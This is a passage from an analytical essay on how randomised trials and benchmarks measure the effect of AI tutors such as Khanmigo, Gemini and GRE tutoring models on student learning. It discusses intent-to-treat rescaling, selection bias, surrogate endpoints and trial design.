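The lottery justifies using the same A for both groups, but it cannot guarantee the calculation's other assumptions. Assignment to the tutor must affect scores only through taking part, so students who never attend must gain nothing from, say, a teacher who has more time for them. If the effect varies between students, e is the average for those who took part because of their assignment, and it may not apply to anyone else. The calculation also requires that no student would take part only if assigned to the comparison group.

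In the second year of the Khanmigo trial, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.084 SD. Students in the Khanmigo grades spent an average of 61% of their terms in the remedial sessions, and the comparison grades had practically no access to the programme. The effect of a full year in the sessions is therefore

0.084 ÷ 0.61 = 0.14 SD

Oreopoulos and Low report 0.142, presumably because their statistical model gives a slightly lower participation rate than the simple average. "Participation" here means being scheduled for the sessions, so a student who attended all year and never wrote to Khanmigo counts as a full participant.

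Dividing by 0.61 increases the estimate and its margin of error by the same proportion, so the larger estimate is not stronger evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.28 SD.

The most questionable assumption is that students got nothing from the programme in the terms after they left. What they learned in the sessions may have kept helping them in ordinary lessons. If a term outside the sessions brought half the benefit of a term inside, the effect of a full year inside would be 0.084 ÷ (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5), or 0.10 SD. Oreopoulos and Low say in a note to their results by term that the figure for participants is an upper bound if students keep some benefit after leaving.

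### Which number Khan Academy prefers

In his response to the trial, Khan chose 0.14 SD as "the number I want to anchor on" and argued that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the result. Oreopoulos and Low also report 0.14 in their abstract, but they give the smaller figures first and emphasise how little students used the tutor. Khan acknowledges this difference in emphasis. The three figures answer different questions:

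| Estimate | Question |
|---|---|
| 0.06 SD | How much did being in a Khanmigo grade raise scores in an average year of the trial? |
| 0.08 SD | How much did it raise them in the second year, when students practised for longer? |
| 0.14 SD | How much would a full second year in the sessions raise scores, if students gained nothing once they had left? |

A district planning to put all its struggling students into the programme should expect an effect similar to the first two estimates, because some of those students will leave during the year. But Khan has a point that students who leave because they have caught up are not rejecting the product, and their absence doesn't suggest it worked badly for those who remained. For a student who is likely to need help all year, 0.14 is the more relevant estimate if its assumptions hold.

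However, the researchers rescaled the effect on all students, so Khan is wrong to write that they "isolated" those who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. When they did limit the analysis to students still scheduled for sessions, using data from all five terms, the effect was 0.039 SD a term, practically the same as the 0.040 for the full sample. Rescaling the 0.040 instead, by dividing it by the average participation rate over those terms (about 74%), gives 0.054.

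The restricted sample may have lost the students who responded best, as Oreopoulos and Low argue. The students who had left may instead have benefited about as much as those who stayed, in which case the division exaggerates the effect on participants. The estimates are too imprecise to show which is true. They also cannot be used to test Khan's suggestion that the effect would have been even larger if the students who left had stayed.

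None of the three numbers is the effect of talking to Khanmigo. When Oreopoulos and Low use the same method to estimate that effect, each weekly chat appears to raise scores by 0.040 SD, which they consider implausible for a single conversation. Assignment to a Khanmigo grade increased both chats and practice, so dividing the gain by either measure attributes all of it to that measure.

### Twelve hours of Gemini

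The Sierra Leone trial reports two dosage estimates that seem to contradict each other. One is a gain of 0.016 SD for each hour of Gemini, which for the intended 12 hours comes to 12 × 0.016, or about 0.19 SD. The other is a gain of 0.380 SD for students who completed at least 12 hours. Both start from the same intent-to-treat effect, 0.258 SD, but they divide it by different things:

0.258 ÷ 15 hours = 0.017 SD per hour

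0.258 ÷ 0.69 = 0.37 SD for reaching 12 hours

The small differences from the published figures probably come from rounding and from the adjustments in the statistical model. The two results differ greatly from each other because the second calculation treats the 31% of students who fell short of 12 hours as if they had gained nothing. It counts a student who attended 11 hours of lessons with Gemini the same as one who attended none, and credits any benefit from those 11 hours to the students who reached 12.

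Suppose, for example, that students below the threshold averaged 8 hours, a figure the report doesn't give. The rest must then have averaged about 18 hours to bring the overall average to 15. If each hour is worth 0.017 SD, the students below the threshold gained about 0.14 SD and those above it about 0.31 SD, but the method gives 0.37 SD for those above. That number is also easy to misread as the effect of exactly 12 hours, which at the same hourly rate would be only about 0.2 SD.

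The hourly figure fits the data better because it counts everyone's hours, but it assumes that every hour helps equally. Google and Fab AI conclude from it that students who used Gemini more benefited more. The figure can't show that, because the lottery only determined whether a class used Gemini, and teachers and students decided for how long. If the whole benefit had come from the first three hours, dividing it by the total hours used would still have given 0.017 SD an hour.

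Oreopoulos and Low face the same difficulty in estimating the gain per hour of practice in Tennessee. Comparing school terms does not resolve it. Between spring 2025 and winter 2026, average practice in the Khanmigo grades rose from 2.7 to 4.8 hours per student, but the estimated effect fell from 0.038 to 0.021 SD. Oreopoulos and Low attribute such differences to noise around a common effect, which is reasonable given the margins of error.

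This rescaling adds no evidence that the programme works. In Sierra Leone, the p-value was 0.029 for the intent-to-treat effect, 0.026 for the effect per hour and 0.029 for the threshold estimate. The 95% interval for the 0.380 estimate runs from 0.040 to 0.719. Any doubt about the standard error of the intent-to-treat effect also applies to the two rescaled estimates.

### Why heavy users are a poor comparison

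A simpler way to study dosage is to compare students who used a tutor a lot with students who used it little. Researchers did this with Goblins, a maths practice website whose AI tutor talks with students, answers in writing and draws on a virtual whiteboard. About 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all.

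Students were not randomly assigned to solve two problems a week. In a hypothetical group of students who all had the same maths score the previous spring, half are diligent and will gain 0.25 SD more than the others over the coming year, with or without Goblins. If 70% of the diligent students and 30% of the others become regular users, 70% of the regular users are diligent, compared with 30% of the rest. The regular users will finish ahead by (0.70 − 0.30) × 0.25 = 0.10 SD, even if the tutor teaches them nothing.

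According to Goblins, the study compared classmates who had the same teachers, which accounts for differences between teachers but not between students in the same class. The bias could also make the tutor look worse than it is, because the schools encouraged teachers to use Goblins with struggling students and the adjustment may miss some of the reasons they were struggling. Robinson's trials, at least, suggest that selection usually makes the product look better. Among the children without a human tutor, those who used the AI platform tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education services.

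The size of the Goblins result is another reason for caution. In *What Makes Goblins' Pedagogy So Effective?*, the company's chief executive, Sawyer Altman, estimates that two problems a week take about five minutes, so a student who did only the minimum of 50 problems over the year would have spent about two hours. At the rate estimated for Khan Academy in Tennessee, a gain of 0.11 SD would take about 15 hours. Many regular users did more than the minimum, and short exercises that a teacher has chosen may be unusually effective. Barshay notes that ASSISTments, an older platform, has had strong results with fairly small amounts of such practice. But differences between the students could easily account for much of the gap.

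Altman attributes the result to the product and puts it at 0.24 SD, more than double the figure Barshay reports. The company also says that students who solved ten problems a week gained more than six extra months of learning. A steady rise in scores with use does not establish that the product caused the gains, because the same pattern would appear if the most diligent students solved the most problems. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial.

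The usage figures are more informative because they require no comparison group. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, which is good for educational software. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects that the spoken conversation, a cartoon version of the student's own teacher, and support for several languages helped. Teachers' control over assignments may have helped too. But as in the 5 percent problem, few students reached a more commonly recommended level of use, with only 6% using Goblins for half an hour a week.

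### Randomising the dose

Researchers can test whether more use leads to more learning by randomly assigning classes to different amounts of time with the tutor, which might be none, 30 minutes or 60 minutes a week. Not every class would keep to its assigned time, so the main comparison would be between the amounts assigned rather than the amounts used. The result would also depend on what the 60-minute classes gave up for the extra half hour. If they gave up ordinary maths, the trial would measure the effect of replacing that teaching with the tutor. If the time came from elsewhere, the estimate would include the benefit of extra maths.

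A trial like this would have to be large. An extra half hour a week adds up to 15 hours over 30 weeks, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.11 SD at the rate estimated in Tennessee. If researchers assign whole schools and have good baseline scores, they need more than 100 schools to detect a difference of about that size, and those schools would fill only two of the three arms.

Students in Tennessee practised longer without chatting more, so more minutes would not necessarily mean more tutoring. Researchers could separate the two by varying practice time and access to the tutor independently, as Oreopoulos and colleagues did with the AI and the mastery rule in the NUMI experiment. They could also randomise how the tutor appears. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default, it could have measured the effect on both use and learning by randomising which schools got the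 change.

A third method is to randomise encouragement, as Robinson and colleagues did, and estimate the tutor's effect from the resulting difference in use. This works only if the encouragement changes use substantially and doesn't affect learning in any other way. In their trials, it changed use by only a few minutes. Ten minutes of conversation with an adult or an older student could also directly help or harm a child's reading.

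### What low use does and does not reveal

What a school gets from an AI tutor depends on how much its students use it, so low use is a real result. If students average five minutes a week despite having time scheduled for it, the school has good reason not to renew the contract, even if the underlying model can explain a text well.

The same low use means that the trial reveals little about how well the model teaches. In the Khanmigo trial, the median student wrote to the tutor in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Suppose that a student understands a mistake 40% of the time without the tutor and 60% of the time after talking to it. With conversations after 17% of mistakes, the overall rate is

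0.17 × 60% + 0.83 × 40% = 43.4%

A better model that raised the 60% to 80% would bring the overall rate to only 46.8%. Getting students to talk to the original model after half of their mistakes would bring it to 50%. These success rates are invented, but they show why it would be hard to tell a good model from a mediocre one in a trial with so few conversations.

How much students use a tutor may depend on how good it is, though. Oreopoulos and Low blame the low use mainly on students' reluctance to seek help and to make an effort whose benefits come later. But students may also have stopped writing because the replies did not help them. Oreopoulos and Low leave open whether students would use a tutor more if it could speak, see their work or remember earlier sessions. If they would, a more capable model could raise the dosage as well as the benefit of each conversation, and the calculation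 above would understate its value.

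## Whether benchmark scores predict effects on learners

Benchmarks do not randomise people, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, so a high score does not imply that a model's users will do better on real tasks. If scores predicted learning, schools could use them to choose an AI tutor and would need far fewer trials, but researchers have rarely tested directly whether they do. One experiment that comes close to a direct test compared 12 AI tutors and found no detectable difference in how much students learned from them, even though experts clearly preferred some to others.

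### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have a similar problem. It can take years to find out whether a new drug prevents strokes, but only weeks to find out whether it lowers blood pressure. They call blood pressure a surrogate endpoint, meaning a quick measure that stands in for the outcome of interest.

Before relying on a surrogate, researchers need evidence that treatments which improve it more also improve the outcome more. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo.

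For an AI tutor, the benchmark score is the surrogate and learning is the outcome. Even if students whose conversations earned high marks for pedagogy also learned more, a school could not infer from this correlation whether its students would learn more from a model with a higher score. Keen students may get better replies because they explain where they are stuck, and they may learn more from any tutor.

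### An experiment that would test the scores

The most direct test would put several models with different scores into one product and randomly assign students among them. The prompt, exercises and screen would stay the same, and all the students would later take the same test without AI. If model j has score sⱼ and its students average yⱼ on the test, researchers could fit the line

yⱼ = a + b × sⱼ + eⱼ

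where b is the extra learning for each point of score, and eⱼ is the part of the model's result that its score does not explain. A useful score needs a positive b and small values of eⱼ. It should also predict the result for a new model that played no part in fitting the line.

Two or three models are too few to test whether a benchmark score predicts effects on learners. A score unrelated to learning would still put three models in the right order one time in six. With five models, the chance falls to 1 in 120.

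Researchers could randomise individual students for this experiment, because classmates with different models would see the same screen and teachers would have no reason to treat them differently. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between two models would take about 12,500 students without a baseline test. That is a large trial, but Adak and colleagues note that systems like Khanmigo already reach millions of students.

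Comparing separate trials is a poor way to test whether benchmark scores predict effects on learners. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 56% on the TutorBench leaderboard and GPT-4o scores 36%. Students in Sierra Leone gained from lessons with Gemini, while grades were lower among University of Maryland students who had an assistant built on GPT-4o. Those two results match the order of the scores, but students in Nigeria used GPT-4, which is older than either model, and gained about as much as those in Sierra Leone. The three trials also had different subjects, tests and comparison groups, any of which could explain the results. Adding more trials would not solve the problem if newer models also tended to go into better-run programmes.

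A model's benchmark score can fail to predict its effect even within one trial. In Bastani's experiment, GPT-4 harmed learners as an ordinary chat window but not with the guarded prompt, a difference that a single score for GPT-4 could not have predicted.

### Twelve AI tutors in one experiment

The GRE experiment in *StudentBench* comes close to the ideal design, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to AI tutors with the same interface and prompts. Twelve of the tutors covered both the maths and verbal sections. After adjustment for students' starting scores, average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 percentage points, and the differences between tutors were not significant (p = 0.755, corrected for multiple tests).

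Experts found it much easier to tell the models apart. A separate group of 51 experienced GRE tutors made 2,028 blind comparisons of the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and for most pairs of models the margins of error did not overlap. The experts favoured Anthropic's models, particularly the Opus ones, but the three Opus tutors ranked first, sixth and tenth of the 12 in learning gains.

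The pedagogy score, which counts how many of six teaching behaviours appear in a conversation, was no better as a guide:

| Tutor | Pedagogy score (out of 100) | Gain on the unaided test (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66 | 12.1 |
| Human tutors | 61 | 14.9 |

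Based on the published figures, the rank correlation between pedagogy score and gain across the 12 AI tutors is about zero (1 would mean that both put the tutors in the same order). Human tutors had the lowest pedagogy score but a larger gain than nine of the AI tutors. However, the scoring rules were designed for typed chat and may not suit spoken lessons. The researchers say they did not validate the six rules as predictors of learning.

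The experiment could have missed a real relationship, because each AI tutor had only about 160 sessions. The 12 tutors' average gains have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 1.2. The tutors may therefore have been almost equally effective, in which case no score could have predicted which would do best, or they may have differed by amounts too small for the experiment to detect. A difference between two tutors had to be nearly 5 points to be reliably detectable, while AI tutoring as a whole added only 6.15 points compared with unrelated videos.

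The results may also hide differences in how well the models held students' attention, because the researchers excluded students who took little part. They excluded from 3% of otherwise eligible sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash to 15% with Claude Opus 5, the tutor with the highest pedagogy score. Including these sessions barely changed Opus 5's average gain, but a model that loses more students in an hour could lose many more over a term.

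### A clue that works for students but not for models

The same data contain an example of the surrogate problem. In maths sessions, students sent more messages when the AI replied faster, and students who sent more messages got more practice problems right. Those who got more problems right also gained more on the final test, by about 5.6 points for every ten extra correct problems. A developer might conclude that a faster model would teach more.

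Across the 12 tutors, reply time had practically no correlation with students' average gain (−0.01). GPT-5.4 mini typically replied in 1.9 seconds and its students gained 13.0 points, while GPT-5.5 Pro took 31 seconds and its students gained 15.7. The number of messages was not a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.20. Students who do a lot of correct practice may be more able or more motivated than their starting scores suggest, which could explain some of their gains.

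In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) classified 14,637 replies from GPT-4o mini to 203 students in an ordinary university course. They sorted the replies by how directly each one helped, from asking the student to try again to giving a complete solution, and tested whether directness helped predict scores on three exams that students took without AI. Adding it to students' earlier results and types of question explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation in scores, and none of these improvements was significant.

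This is weak evidence against the pedagogy benchmarks that reward hints. The model had no teaching instructions, and more than 95% of its replies gave either a detailed explanation or a full solution, so Lee and colleagues could not have learned much about a tutor that mostly gives hints. Students also influenced the replies through what they asked, so the study cannot show what would have happened with a different tutor.

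### The steps between a score and an effect

A model with a higher benchmark score can improve learning only if students use the tutor and come to understand something new from it. The help must also be better than what they would otherwise have had, and they must still know the material later, without the tutor.

Some of a model's benchmark advantage may not carry over to the product students use, because researchers often run benchmarks through an API, the connection that software uses to reach a model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states this problem in its title. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) adds that models with similar capability scores can behave differently enough to affect their users differently.

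An invented example shows how a better model can leave the effect on learners unchanged. A practice website shows a worked solution after every mistake, which is enough for students to understand half of their mistakes. Students can also ask an AI tutor. The old model replies at once and succeeds 60% of the time. The new one succeeds 70% of the time, but students use it half as often because it is slower and asks more questions.

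| For every 100 mistakes | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Student asks the tutor | 20 | 10 |
| Student understands after asking | 12 | 7 |
| Student would have understood anyway from the worked solution | 10 | 5 |
| Extra mistakes understood because of the tutor | 2 | 2 |
| Still understood in an unaided test, if half are forgotten | 1 | 1 |

A benchmark would correctly rank the new model higher, and a trial would correctly find no difference in learning. If students had asked the new model as often as the old one, they would have understood 2 extra mistakes at the final test instead of 1. A small improvement in a model can therefore matter a lot when the alternative is almost as good, provided students still use the model.

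Adak and colleagues describe cases in which one of the steps failed or something other than the replies improved results. A tutor called Ruffle&Riley increased students' engagement, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term than students who read instead. In a five-month high school study, students did better on an unaided final exam when software adapted the order of their exercises than when the order was fixed. A benchmark that scores single replies would not measure this benefit.

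### Chatbots for medical decisions

Research on medical advice shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, often an internet search.

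When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a condition.

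The transcripts show that information was lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out important symptoms. People then often left the right suggestion out of their final answers. Students could have the same difficulties with an AI tutor if they cannot explain what confuses them about fractions, or cannot tell which part of a long reply matters.

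Bean and colleagues also checked whether two kinds of benchmark predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In some cases the model scored above 80% on the questions while its users were right less than 20% of the time. Simulated conversations, in which another language model played the patient, overestimated how well real people would do. How often these simulated patients named a relevant condition also did not predict which situations real people would find hard. Tutoring benchmarks that use simulated students may have the same problems.

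Bean and colleagues used models from 2024 and hypothetical illnesses, and they measured immediate decisions rather than learning. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the models' users would do better too.

### AI tools for programmers

A randomised study of software developers shows why benchmark scores need checking and how quickly a trial can become outdated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In early 2025, when models already did well on coding benchmarks, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's (2026) account of a follow-up.

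In the follow-up, which began in August 2025, ten developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the study missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

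School trials could run into the same problem. A school that already depends on an AI tutor may refuse to let half its classes go without one, and students in the comparison group can open a chatbot at home. Comparing two models in the same product avoids the first difficulty, since every student gets a tutor.

### Where scores and trials agree

Pedagogy benchmarks penalise models that give away answers, and the harm from unrestricted GPT-4 in Bastani's experiment supports doing so. Google's models also did well in both benchmarks and school trials. Experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in the LearnLM team's arena. In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI found that Gemini mostly taught as those experts would want, with guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and direct solutions in 2.1%. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, students taught by LearnLM with a human supervisor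 did at least as well on every outcome as those taught by a human tutor alone.

These results are consistent with the idea that models that score well also teach well, but they hardly test it. Both Google trials compared one company's model with ordinary lessons or human tutors, so neither could show whether a lower-scoring model would have done worse.

Expert ratings can identify some faults that students notice. In the GRE experiment, students could dispute the answer to a practice problem, and in maths they disputed fewer answers from the models whose problems the experts had rated highly (a rank correlation of 0.71). A school would reasonably prefer a tutor whose answer key students can trust, even if better problems did not measurably improve learning.

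### Slow trials and fast-changing models

The main argument against relying on trials is that they take too long and cost too much. The GRE researchers offered participants $50 a session, so the 2,469 sessions they analysed would have cost more than $120,000 in payments alone. A school trial also needs people to train teachers, run tests and keep devices working. Even then, its result may not apply to a school with different students or a different timetable.

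The model may also change during the trial or before the results come out. In Sierra Leone, Google updated the Gemini app on 18 November 2025, so students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. All the Gemini classes switched at the same time and took no test at that point, so the researchers cannot tell how much each model contributed. Newer Gemini models were already available when the report appeared in May 2026.

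The update also makes the conversations harder to interpret. Ghahramani reports that the share of students' questions aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, and takes this as proof that students wanted to understand the work. Some of the rise may have come from the new model responding differently or from the prompts that teachers wrote.

AI tools for programmers changed so quickly that one participant in METR's first study warned against citing its result even three months later. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, the participant found it plausible that earlier tools had slowed the work down, but much harder to believe that the newer models did.

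If students learn about equally from any good recent model, as the GRE results suggest they might, a trial of last year's model is still a useful guide to this year's. An old trial becomes much less relevant when a new model changes how the product works, for example by letting students speak to the tutor or show it their written work.

### Short trials, repeated

Google and Fab AI are responding to the problem by running trials faster and repeating them in several countries. Their report on Sierra Leone is dated about seven months after the first lessons, whereas the Khanmigo trial lasted two school years. They chose to let the app update on its normal schedule, so they tested Gemini as a school would use it, including any changes made during the trial. Ghahramani says Google is also publishing a guide to its trial methods so that others can run similar studies.

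Repeating trials should make the average result more precise. If four trials each had a standard error of 0.115 SD, the figure published for Sierra Leone, their average would have a standard error of 0.115 ÷ √4, or about 0.058 SD. This assumes that the published figure is right and that the trials are independent. The average would still be misleading if researchers published only the successful trials, or if the effect varied so much between countries that no school could expect the average. Eight-week trials also cannot measure what students remember a year later, however many are run.

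Developers could learn more from model updates by randomising which students get them first. A company could give a new model to half of its students, chosen by lottery, and to the rest a term later. A test taken without the tutor at the end of the first term would show whether students learned more with the new model than with the old one. After several updates, the company could check whether its benchmark predicts learning, and students would have had a tutor throughout.

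### Which decisions need a trial

A developer choosing among 20 models cannot run a school trial of each, so benchmarks are the practical way to discard those that make too many mistakes or give away answers. Benchmarks are also useful before an update goes live, if the developer tests the model with the product's own prompt. At that stage, catching a serious new fault matters more than predicting exactly how much students will learn.

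Benchmark scores are much less useful for choosing between two good models. On current evidence, a developer could reasonably give more weight to cost and speed than to a few points on a pedagogy benchmark. In the GRE experiment, an hour with the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B cost about 7 cents, compared with $21.24 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Students gained 13.1 points with Gemma and 15.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

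A school deciding whether to replace two maths lessons a week with an AI tutor needs a trial that compares the tutor with those lessons. A school that only wants to know whether to turn on the chat in its practice software needs only an experiment like NUMI. A ministry planning to supply a whole country needs results from ordinary schools without extra staff on site. It can rarely supply every school at once, so it should be able to randomise which schools get the tutor first.
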